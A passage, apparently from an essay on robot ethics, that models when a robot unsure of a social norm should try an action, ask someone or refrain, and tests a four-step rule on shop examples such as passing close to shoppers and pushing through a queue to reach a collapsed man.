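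An agent that is unsure about a norm can try the action, ask somebody, or leave it alone. As before, let $G$ be the total gain if the action turns out to be acceptable, $q$ the chance that it is, and $\mathbb{E}[H]$ the expected harm to others from one trial. Let $c$ be the cost of asking, including the time of anyone who has to wait. If the answer is reliable, asking reveals the same thing as trying, so the values are

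$$\text{try: } qG - \mathbb{E}[H] \qquad \text{ask: } qG - c \qquad \text{leave alone: } 0$$

A large gain can justify learning a norm, but it doesn't affect whether the robot should try or ask, because the robot learns the same thing either way. If somebody nearby knows the answer, the robot should ask whenever asking would be less of a burden than the expected harm from trying.

Irreversible harm and consent need separate limits, because a large enough $G$ would otherwise outweigh them. This gives a rule with four steps:

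1. Don't run a trial that could do irreversible harm, unless doing nothing could also do irreversible harm.
2. Don't run a trial that would cost anybody more than a trivial amount unless they have agreed to it.
3. If somebody who knows can answer in time, and asking costs less than the expected harm, ask.
4. Otherwise, try the action if $qG$ exceeds $\mathbb{E}[H]$. In a fleet, let one robot try it and tell the others.

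The expected gain from trying the left-hand door is 25 minutes, and the harm is a few seconds of annoyance, say a tenth of a minute. Nobody could get hurt, and the annoyance is trivial, so the first two steps allow the trial. Asking a member of staff would take a minute, which is more than the harm, so the robot should just try the door.

**Passing close to people.** A trial could show whether shoppers accept the robot passing within 30 centimetres of them in a narrow aisle. Suppose there is again an even chance that they do, which would save 1,000 minutes over a year, and that the trial would annoy 20 people for half a minute each. The first step rules out this trial because the robot might knock over someone frail, even though the expected gain of 500 minutes far exceeds the 10 minutes of annoyance. The shop could instead ask customers, or test a light, padded robot on volunteers.

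It is hard to decide what "could" means. Driving down any aisle carries some tiny risk of breaking somebody's hip. If a risk of one in a billion rules out a trial, the robot can't enter the shop, but if a risk of one in 1,000 doesn't, the first step protects nobody. The rule doesn't set a threshold, so somebody has to choose one between those two numbers.

A man has collapsed at the far end of a shop, and a queue blocks the robot bringing him a defibrillator. The robot has never seen anyone push through a queue without an objection. The first step doesn't settle the matter, because doing nothing could also do irreversible harm. The second step is for trials, and the robot isn't trying to learn anything, so it needn't stop just because nobody in the queue has agreed to be pushed. PAVE's questions about legitimacy are more useful. Obeying the norm could let the man die, so breaking it may be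 necessary. But there is a polite alternative, so the robot should first ask people loudly to move. If they don't, it should push through slowly, since that is the smallest violation that would work.

Suppose a minute's delay lowers the man's chance of survival by 10 percentage points, and pushing through slowly has a one in 10,000 chance of seriously injuring somebody. If the robot is sure that he is ill, it should clearly push through. But even if it were only 2% sure, the expected gain of 0.2 percentage points would be 20 times the risk. A robot that acted on this calculation would push through the queue for 49 people tying their shoelaces for every one who needed help. Calling out to ask whether he is all right would take a few seconds and avoid most of these mistakes. If the shop is noisy and he doesn't answer, a robot following the rule would still have to guess whether he is ill.

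The rule also works badly in the shop where teenagers are supposed to wait. If the robot takes its turn behind a teenager, 20 regulars may each be annoyed for a minute, while the teenager saves five minutes. If the regulars' annoyance counts as harm, the total favours making the teenager wait, and the rule protects any unfair norm that enough people like. If it doesn't count, somebody has to decide which kinds of annoyance are legitimate, which the robot can't learn from people's glares.
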